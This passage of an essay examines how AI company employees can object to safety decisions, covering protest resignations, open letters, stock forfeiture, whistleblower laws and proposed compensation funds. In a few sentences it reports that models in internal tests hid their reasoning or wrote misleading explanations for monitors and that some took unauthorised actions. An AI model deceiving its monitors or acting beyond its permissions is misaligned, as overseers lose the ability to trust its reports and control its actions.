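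The episode supports Hirschman's view that a believable threat to leave gives employees power, but it is less encouraging for anyone planning a safety protest. The employees were trying to restore a chief executive, and their success forced out most of a board that had the power to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits. Another employer was ready to hire all of them, and getting what they wanted would raise the value of their stock. A demand to delay a profitable model would probably lower that value, and a rival willing to hire hundreds of AI researchers would most likely have them work on its own models.

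### A joint threat over safety

*AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, by Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that AI researchers could still bargain together over safety. Alexander thinks companies would rather negotiate than lose a dozen top researchers, each worth tens of millions of dollars and nearly impossible to replace. The researchers wouldn't need an official union, and could call their group a research council if "union" sounded too hostile.

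Alexander also suggests a way to deal with competition between companies. He imagines OpenAI's managers telling researchers to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, arguing that Anthropic will build one if OpenAI doesn't. The researchers could ask a staff group at Anthropic whether it would strike if Anthropic tried to build such a model. If it would, both groups could refuse, and neither company would have to fear falling behind the other. Alexander accepts that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the model, and that such a pact might be legally doubtful.

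Threatening to strike puts less unvested stock at risk than threatening to resign, because strikers normally hope to return to their jobs and keep vesting. This also gives companies a reason to believe the threat. However, the company may dismiss the organisers, who would then lose their unvested stock. Objecting as a group is safer than objecting alone, but the first person to ask colleagues to join doesn't yet have that protection.

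### Objecting without leaving in 2026

The largest public objection by people still working at AI companies was probably *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,134 employees published on July 28, 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They warned that automating AI research might speed up progress until people could no longer understand or control the results. Because no company or country wanted to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together.

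According to The Decoder, the open letter's signatories did not call for a pause and disagreed with one another. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but wanted a plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, which also includes Andrew Trask's count of signatures on the first evening. Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn, so his percentages of staff who signed are rough.

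| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Signing was a fairly safe way to object, since an employee has little reason to fear punishment for agreeing with her chief executive. Dario Amodei signed, both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 people signed anonymously (copy of the list by akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). They may have feared their managers, or only online abuse.

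The wide support depended on mild wording. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, thought the statement was "softpedaling". He objected to its opening, in which the signatories wrote that a good outcome from AI was "not guaranteed". He said engineers who thought a bridge might well collapse would not announce that better commutes weren't guaranteed. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was weak but thought a blunter text would have lost many of the most senior signatories.

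The statement is poor evidence of how much staff can change a company's decisions. Its signatories addressed the government and made no threats. Fortune links the training pauses that followed at both companies partly to growing concern among staff, but the companies were also investigating models that had taken unauthorised actions, which was a strong reason to pause even without the statement.

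### Hubinger's reply to Coxon

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, went further than the petition while keeping his job. When Coxon resigned, Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

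Hubinger was more specific than Coxon and better placed to know, because he ran the work he was describing. There are no reports that Anthropic punished him, and he was still in his post in late November. An Anthropic employee can evidently say something very damaging without losing unvested stock, at least if he is senior and the chief executive largely agrees with him. A junior employee who accused the company of breaking a specific promise might fare worse.

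But Hubinger was replying to a resignation, and far fewer people would have noticed him without it. Stanciuc writes that both men saw the same trap, that nobody can stop alone, and that Coxon decided he could no longer work under that reasoning while Hubinger decided he could. Coxon's departure also led others to speak up. Isaac and Conger's *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* reports, citing six people, that some employees of leading AI companies were now urging top executives to pause development until they had proper safeguards.

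Coxon's resignation does not fit the story of the Nigerian railways, where the loudest customers left and the criticism stopped. Freight customers switched to lorries quietly, whereas Coxon told everyone why he was leaving, which gave the people who stayed an occasion to speak.

### The unreleased models

Mills (2026) published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* on November 24, 2026, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies told her that many employees no longer thought the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Models in tests had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

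Employees said they feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The company also said that it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security.

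Mills did not name the employees, which protects their jobs and stock but prevents outsiders from judging how senior they are or how many of the two dozen work at the companies. Their warning still reached politicians quickly. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reported that Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly. To testify, they would have to give up the anonymity that protects them.

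### The case for staying

People who stay know what the company is training and can argue against a decision before it is final. Those who leave soon fall behind, as several former employees told New York Magazine. But an employee who would never leave can know everything and still have no influence, as Hirschman argued about the Vietnam officials. Wiblin asks staff to object "loudly and clearly" and sometimes to quit. In November he urged Anthropic's employees to oppose a draft federal bill the company had been promoting, because he thought it would make it too hard for governments to halt dangerous training. Anthropic has said it will rewrite part of the bill, though outsiders had also criticised it fiercely online.

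A second argument is that resigning changes little because the company will hire someone else. *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a post on an AI safety forum, urged staff to quit. One commenter, who put the chance that AI will kill everyone above 50%, replied that a replacement would probably be almost as good at making models more capable and would care far less about the danger. The commenter preferred that worried people stay until many employees could press for a pause together.

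That conflicts with Alexander's argument for organising, although both are reasons to stay. A joint threat to walk out is weak if companies can easily replace researchers. But if they can't, a researcher who leaves slows the company down, which is what someone who objects to the race wants. How replaceable researchers are surely varies from person to person. A recent hire in a large team is easier to replace than one of the few people who know how to run a very large training run, so the replacement argument applies least to the people with the most bargaining power.

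The argument is different for safety researchers, whose work is meant to reduce the danger. If they leave, the company may build the same models with fewer people checking them. Some people have joined AI companies for similar reasons. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving a large funder of AI safety work to help design Claude's character. But a safety team can also make a company look more careful than it is, and the team's methods can help make a product good enough to sell.

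Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz disagree about whether worried employees should quit AI companies. Alexander's *Against SURA* criticises the view that they should all quit, whatever their role and however responsible their company is. According to Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander agrees that a global pause would be best but thinks it probably won't happen. Without a pause, he argues, people's safety will depend partly on how many employees at AI companies take the danger seriously, and a campaign to make them quit would reduce that number. Mowshowitz replies that people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone, and that quitting while raising the alarm clearly works.

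Much of the dispute depends on how dangerous a world without a pause would be. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving if there is a pause. Suppose also that a wave of resignations raises the chance of a pause from 10% to 12%, but cuts the chance of surviving without one by about a thirtieth of its original value (3% in the table), because fewer careful people remain at the companies.

| Chance of surviving without a pause | Overall chance if they stay | Overall chance if they leave |
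|---|---|---|
| 60%, falling to 58.2% | 63.0% | 62.0% |
| 20%, falling to 19.4% | 27.0% | 27.9% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why two people could agree about what resignations achieve and still give opposite advice. The optimist wants careful people to stay, and the pessimist wants them to leave and campaign for a pause.

### Staying to give the money away

An employee who would donate her stock has another reason to stay. In the earlier example, a researcher who leaves in month 30 after the share price has tripled forfeits $4.5 million. If a non-profit can employ a safety researcher for $200,000 a year, that money, before tax, would pay for more than 22 years of a researcher's work. If she left for a job that pays no stock, the non-profit would receive none of it.

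The argument for staying to donate applies only to unvested stock, since people who leave can still donate whatever has vested, as Coxon has promised to do. If the researcher's work over the next 18 months makes dangerous models more capable, that harm has to be weighed against her gift. She might also change her mind about giving once she has the money.

More money for AI safety may also do less good than it used to. If even 1% of the $112 billion that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away went to AI safety, another $4.5 million would increase that funding by only 0.4%. Well-informed people who are free to criticise the companies are still rare. But the co-founders have not yet given most of the money, and a small group that criticises Anthropic might prefer a donor who doesn't run the company.

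After Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, a LessWrong user asked whether his freedom to speak was worth more than what the money could have done, assuming he would have used it for good causes. He had already left the company, so his only choice was whether to sign and keep the money. Kokotajlo had already told another user that he didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it.

The New York Times estimated Kokotajlo's vested stock at $1.7 million, enough to pay a non-profit researcher for eight and a half years. His freedom to speak helped to expose terms that may have bound more than 500 people, and he went on to organise the open letter on the right to warn. That seems worth more than the researcher's work, though Vox might have obtained the documents without him. OpenAI let him keep the stock in the end, so he may have had both the money and the freedom to speak, but he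 couldn't have known that when he decided.

### The case for leaving

People who leave can criticise the company without risking their jobs, though they remain bound by the confidentiality agreement they signed on joining. Hubinger's example shows that some people have a good deal of freedom to criticise while still employed, but that freedom depends on Anthropic's continued tolerance. Employees with less tolerant managers may learn the limits only by crossing them, as the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 seem to have done.

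Someone who leaves also stops contributing to work she thinks is wrong. The argument that she will be replaced is an objection to the claim that leaving slows the company, but she might accept that someone else will do the work and still think it matters that she doesn't.

The third advantage is attention. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Coxon's thread had 169 million views by September 13, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Attention is not the same as a change in policy. Amodei said he agreed with much of what Coxon wrote, then published an essay with a plan under which Anthropic would continue to build more powerful models. But the essay, which appeared four days after Coxon resigned, also called for a slower pace, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. The resignation probably affected the essay's timing, but it can't be the whole explanation,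 given the hacking incidents of that summer.

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, so his departure did little harm to safety research, and he probably had little influence inside Anthropic to lose. Hubinger would have had more reason to stay, since he leads a team and people take his warnings seriously partly because he still works there.

Alexander advises employees to act soon, whether they leave or stay to object, because AI systems could start to replace AI researchers as early as 2027. L in the formula for threats would then shrink for every researcher a company could do without. A researcher hired in 2026 with the $4 million grant from the earlier example would still have most of it unvested at that point, and if she waited the full four years to object, the company might no longer mind losing her.

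## What the law protects, and proposals to make quitting cheaper

If a researcher in the United States objects to her company's conduct and then loses unvested stock, her chances of recovering it in court depend mainly on how she came to leave.

If a company dismisses an employee for making a report that a whistleblower law protects, she can sue for what she lost, though it is unsettled whether this includes unvested stock. If she quits because managers made her job unbearable, a court may treat her resignation as a dismissal. Lawyers call this constructive discharge, and she generally has to show that a reasonable person would have felt forced to leave. Harassment after a report might qualify, but fear of what the company is building almost certainly would not.

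An employee who simply resigns in protest has no claim, because her unvested stock lapses under the terms of her grant and nobody has retaliated against her. Coxon was in this position, and so was Kokotajlo with respect to his unvested units. No law described below would compensate either of them for that loss.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish information about the models' risks and report serious incidents. It also forbids these developers to retaliate against certain employees who report dangers, or to use contracts that prevent such reports (California, 2025). These protections cover reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate.

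The protection for reporting dangers covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, that might mean everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team, and courts may have to decide. Other employees are protected only when they report a breach of the law. Contractors have no protection because lawmakers removed them from the bill, as a California Assembly analysis records.

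The danger must also be very large. California's Labor Code section 1107 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must cause the harm in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. LawAI contrasts this with New York, whose whistleblower law covers danger to even one person and extends to contractors.

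The harm Coxon feared was easily large enough to qualify under California's law, but he announced his fears on X, and the law doesn't protect people who go public, even when the danger is imminent.

An employee who sues must show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. If Korbak, Balesni and Wang met the first requirement, OpenAI would have to show a court the breach of trust it has declined to describe in public. They might not meet it, because the law does not list METR or Redwood Research among the recipients of protected reports. Balesni's talks with a board member and a senior executive are more likely to count as protected reports, if they concerned a danger the law covers.

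The most useful remedy for someone with unvested stock is a temporary court order. A judge can grant one while the case continues if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees into silence. An order that gave a dismissed researcher her job back would probably restart her vesting, but she would still have to claim the instalments she had missed as damages.

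The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which does little to deter a large company. The researcher in the earlier example vested almost that much each day after the share price tripled. A lawsuit is a greater deterrent because the employee can win damages and legal fees.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

No federal law protects AI company employees who report a danger that is not illegal. Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, are trying to change that with a bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Coons's office (2025) said AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements were discouraging people from going to the government.

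The bill covers current and former employees and contractors. They could report a breach of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. The bill sets no 50-person threshold. They could report to managers, regulators or members of Congress, but LawAI doubts that members of Congress count as a "federal authority" under California's law. Being able to report to Congress would matter to the employees Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear from.

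Aschenbrenner's memo about foreign theft of OpenAI's model weights closely fits the bill's security provision. If the bill had been law in 2024, he could have argued that OpenAI broke it by warning him over the memo and by dismissing him, a decision he says relied on that warning. OpenAI could have replied that it dismissed him for sending a document to outside researchers, which the bill does not protect.

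Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want changes. One of the four, Karl Koch, founded and runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that helps insiders raise concerns. The four object to the bill's wording about failing to respond appropriately, because a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. A company with a safety team could nearly always find such a response.

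Under the bill, an employee who won her case would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. The bill does not mention stock. Gitau and colleagues report that courts have sometimes awarded damages for lost stock options but have also called such damages speculative, and that a recent ruling, *Shah v. Skillz*, held that options are not wages.

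Suppose the company illegally fires the researcher from the earlier example in month 30, after the share price has tripled, and she wins her job back a year later. If her salary is $300,000 and she earned nothing in the meantime, she has lost $3.3 million, of which $3 million is stock.

| What the court counts as lost pay | Double back pay | Share of her loss |
|---|---|---|
| Salary only | $600,000 | 18% |
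| Salary and stock | $6.6 million | 200% |

Even if the court counted only her salary as back pay, it might still compensate her for the stock. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to state that back pay includes equity, so that she would know this before reporting. They also want courts to presume retaliation if the company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, as courts already do under another California law.

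Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, propose adding a sentence that would explicitly define taking back equity as a form of retaliation. That would help someone whose company cancelled her vested stock after she went to a regulator. It probably wouldn't have helped Kokotajlo, because OpenAI put his stock at risk for refusing to sign a contract, not for reporting anything.

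The bill was still pending on November 5, 2026 (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). In June, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and in late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent. If neither measure passes before this Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the whistleblower bill. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but a bill with sponsors from both parties could survive the change.

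### The securities rule against silencing people

Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids impeding people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. Sayidali and colleagues explain that a company breaks the rule by imposing an agreement that would impede such reporting, even if nobody stays silent because of it. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 financial year, including one with an $18 million penalty.

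The rule is useful because people often obey agreements that no court would enforce. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in March 2026 that broad nondisclosure agreements discourage reports because employees don't know the terms are unenforceable. Gitau and colleagues want the AI bill to include a similar ban.

The rule does not cover a warning that AI might escape human control, unless the company has also misled investors about the risk. Anthropic listed its shares in November, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. The Act should therefore now cover an Anthropic researcher who believes that the company's filings conceal a safety problem. OpenAI staff will probably not get the same protection until the company lists its shares.

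### European protection

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It protects current and former employees, contractors, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. LawAI thinks California's lack of protection for relatives could discourage people from reporting, because couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

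EU law also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. Gitau and colleagues propose a similar exception for the American bill. An EU employer accused of retaliation has to prove that it had another reason, and the victim can claim full compensation. National law determines how courts calculate compensation, so courts in Paris and Dublin might treat a researcher's unvested stock differently.

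The European Commission's AI Office has its own reporting channel, which Gitau and colleagues call the first in the world to specialise in AI. A researcher in San Francisco could use it to send a report about a model sold in Europe. If her employer then dismissed her in California, a European ban on retaliation would probably do little to protect her.

### Federal plans to override state law

President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal those laws. The main attempt to override them by statute is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)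 describes both measures.

Retaliation is not one of the three areas, so California's ban on it might survive. But part of the ban depends on duties the bill would displace. A researcher who reports that her company has ignored its published safety plan is protected because SB 53 requires the company to follow it. If California could no longer impose that requirement, she would not be reporting a breach of state law. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which 80,000 Hours criticised in November, would cause the same problem because it would bar states from requiring safety plans and incident reports.

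Representative Lori Trahan's office said the FRONTIER Act would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress also passed the whistleblower bill, employees could be protected when they report breaches of the new federal duties. If it passed only the FRONTIER Act, some employees could end up with less protection than they have now, depending on the details. Transparency International U.S. (2025) and other groups urged Congress to add federal whistleblower protection without replacing state laws.

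On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would let state laws stand if they are stricter than the federal law, but the full text has not been released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah legislator Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would protect employees who disclose problems.

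### A fund to repay forfeited stock

In 2024, simeon_c suggested that funders reward Kokotajlo. He thought repaying the whole loss might be too much to ask, but that a smaller sum could still thank Kokotajlo and encourage others not to sign. Another LessWrong user thought the money would do more good if it paid for a lawsuit. OpenAI's threat to take back vested stock seemed unlikely to hold up in court, and a ruling would protect every former employee, including those who had never heard of the fund.

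People who resign in protest can't recover their unvested stock by suing, so a compensation fund is one of the few ways to replace it.

Nobody appears to have set up a fund to replace the stock that employees lose by resigning in protest. The AI Whistleblower Initiative offers grants for whistleblowers' legal defence and helps insiders find lawyers, who often work for free. It also runs Third Opinion, a service that lets employees ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. These services make a legal dispute less frightening, but they don't replace lost stock.

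The researcher who leaves for a non-profit in month 30, after the share price has tripled, loses $4.5 million. Fully repaying ten people like her each year would cost $45 million, enough to employ 225 non-profit researchers at $200,000 each. Few donors would consider the repayments a better use of the money.

A cheaper fund could pay only living costs, perhaps $300,000 a person over two years, or $3 million for ten people. That would help people who can't afford to leave, such as a recent hire with a mortgage or someone whose vested stock has no buyer. It would not persuade someone who can cover living costs but is unwilling to give up $4.5 million.

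The fund would also need donors willing to upset AI companies. Much of the new money for AI safety may come from Anthropic's founders and staff, and a critic they had paid to leave a competitor would not look independent.

### Frequent vesting with no cliff

OpenAI has already ended its vesting cliff to attract recruits, and Anthropic could do the same at little cost. Suppose a company hires 1,000 people a year on $4 million grants, and 50 of them leave after an average of three months. If the grants vested monthly from the start, those 50 would leave with $12.5 million of stock, about 0.3% of the total value granted.

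The change would let people like Coxon keep the stock for the months they had worked, but they would still lose the stock for future work, which is usually the larger loss. A company could reduce that loss by replacing four-year grants with one-year grants at the current share price. A researcher with a $1 million annual grant who left halfway through the year would forfeit $500,000, or $1.5 million if the price had tripled since the grant. With the four-year grant in the earlier example, she would forfeit $4.5 million.

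In exchange, employees would give up the chance that a grant made at an early price becomes enormously valuable. Recruits at fast-growing companies want that chance, so the company would probably have to offer them larger grants. The company would also lose one of its best ways of keeping staff.

### Vesting that continues after a safety resignation

A contract could let an employee who resigns over safety keep vesting for perhaps six months. The closest published proposal is from Gitau and colleagues, who suggest that whistleblowers who suffer retaliation should receive accelerated vesting. Companies already write acceleration clauses for employees who lose their jobs after the company is sold, so such a clause would not be difficult to draft.

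For the researcher in month 30, six more months of vesting at the tripled price would be worth $1.5 million. Ten such resignations a year would cost $15 million, or 0.25% of the $6 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on stock pay in 2025. But if a tenth of its roughly 4,000 staff left in a year and all claimed to be leaving over safety, the cost at $1.5 million each would be $600 million.

The company therefore needs someone to decide which claims are genuine. An outside arbitrator would be better than its managers, who would have a reason to reject claims. It would be hard for the arbitrator to judge whether a fear is sincere, but easier to check whether the employee raised it in writing some months before resigning. SB 53 already requires large developers to have an internal channel for such reports. But employees who planned to leave anyway might file a complaint to qualify, and the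 directors who receive the channel's reports would have more insincere complaints to read.

The contract could also exclude anyone who joins another AI developer, which would rule out most people who leave for a better offer. But California generally refuses to enforce noncompete agreements, and a court might object to this exclusion.

A company could avoid the need to judge objections by giving everyone who resigns three more months of vesting. On the same assumptions, this would cost $300 million for 400 leavers, about 5% of the stock budget. An employee could then object to the company's conduct without having to prove anything or first check whether her objection counted.

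### A guaranteed right to sell

The 2024 open letter on the right to warn asked companies not to punish critics by interfering with vested economic benefits. A clause in each grant agreement could make that enforceable by letting former employees sell in any tender offer on the same terms as current staff. The company could not change the clause without their consent.

When an offer is too small to buy all the stock people want to sell, the cost of treating former staff equally would fall mostly on current employees. Suppose current staff want to sell $1.5 billion of stock and former staff $500 million, but the buyer will take only $1.5 billion. If current staff go first, they sell everything and former staff sell nothing. With equal treatment, each group sells three-quarters of what it wanted to, so current staff sell $375 million less.

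Such a clause would not oblige the company to hold a tender offer. A stronger version would require the company to buy back a departing employee's stock on request at the latest price. That would cost OpenAI little in a case like Ho's, with $700,000 of shares, but the same promise to hundreds of early employees could drain a smaller company's cash. Neither version is needed once a company lists its shares and the lock-up ends.

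### A ban on trading stock for silence

Gitau and colleagues propose making it illegal to impose agreements that could discourage protected reports. California already forbids AI developers to use contracts that prevent such reports. But OpenAI's 2024 release allowed signers to give information to government agencies, so it might have complied with both rules while still stopping signers from talking to a journalist. To stop companies from using earned stock as a threat, a law would have to forbid them to make it depend on any promise not to criticise them.

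This would burden companies very little. They would still have confidentiality agreements to protect their secrets, and OpenAI has operated without its old terms since 2024.

A ban on offering employees unearned stock for their silence is harder to justify. Aschenbrenner turned down that kind of offer, worth nearly a million dollars, but another person in his position might have wanted the money. If the law forbade such offers, some dismissed employees would get no stock but be free to speak. The public would probably gain, at the expense of people who had just lost their jobs.

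### Whether repayment weakens the warning

Repayment makes a protest resignation cheaper, and so less convincing. In the earlier example, resigning was worth $300,000 to someone who wasn't alarmed and $2.3 million to someone who was, so neither would resign at a cost of $3 million. A fund that repaid $1.5 million would halve the cost, and only the alarmed person would resign. If the fund repaid the full $3 million, both would resign.

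A fund could therefore make each person bear a fixed part of the loss, like an insurance deductible. If the first $500,000 were never repaid, someone who was not alarmed but valued the attention at $300,000 would still lose $200,000 by resigning, however large her grant. But the fund would not know how much each applicant values attention, so it could only guess at the right deductible.

The weaker signal matters less when a resignation comes with a specific argument, as Robinson's did, than when it rests largely on the person's word, as Coxon's did.

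If donors had repaid Kokotajlo after he refused to sign, his refusal would have been just as convincing, because he had decided when he expected to lose the money. But simeon_c wanted to set a precedent, and once people expect repayment, they give up less by resigning, so their resignations are less convincing. A fund that promised nothing and paid only afterwards would avoid this problem, but few people would risk resigning in the hope of being paid.
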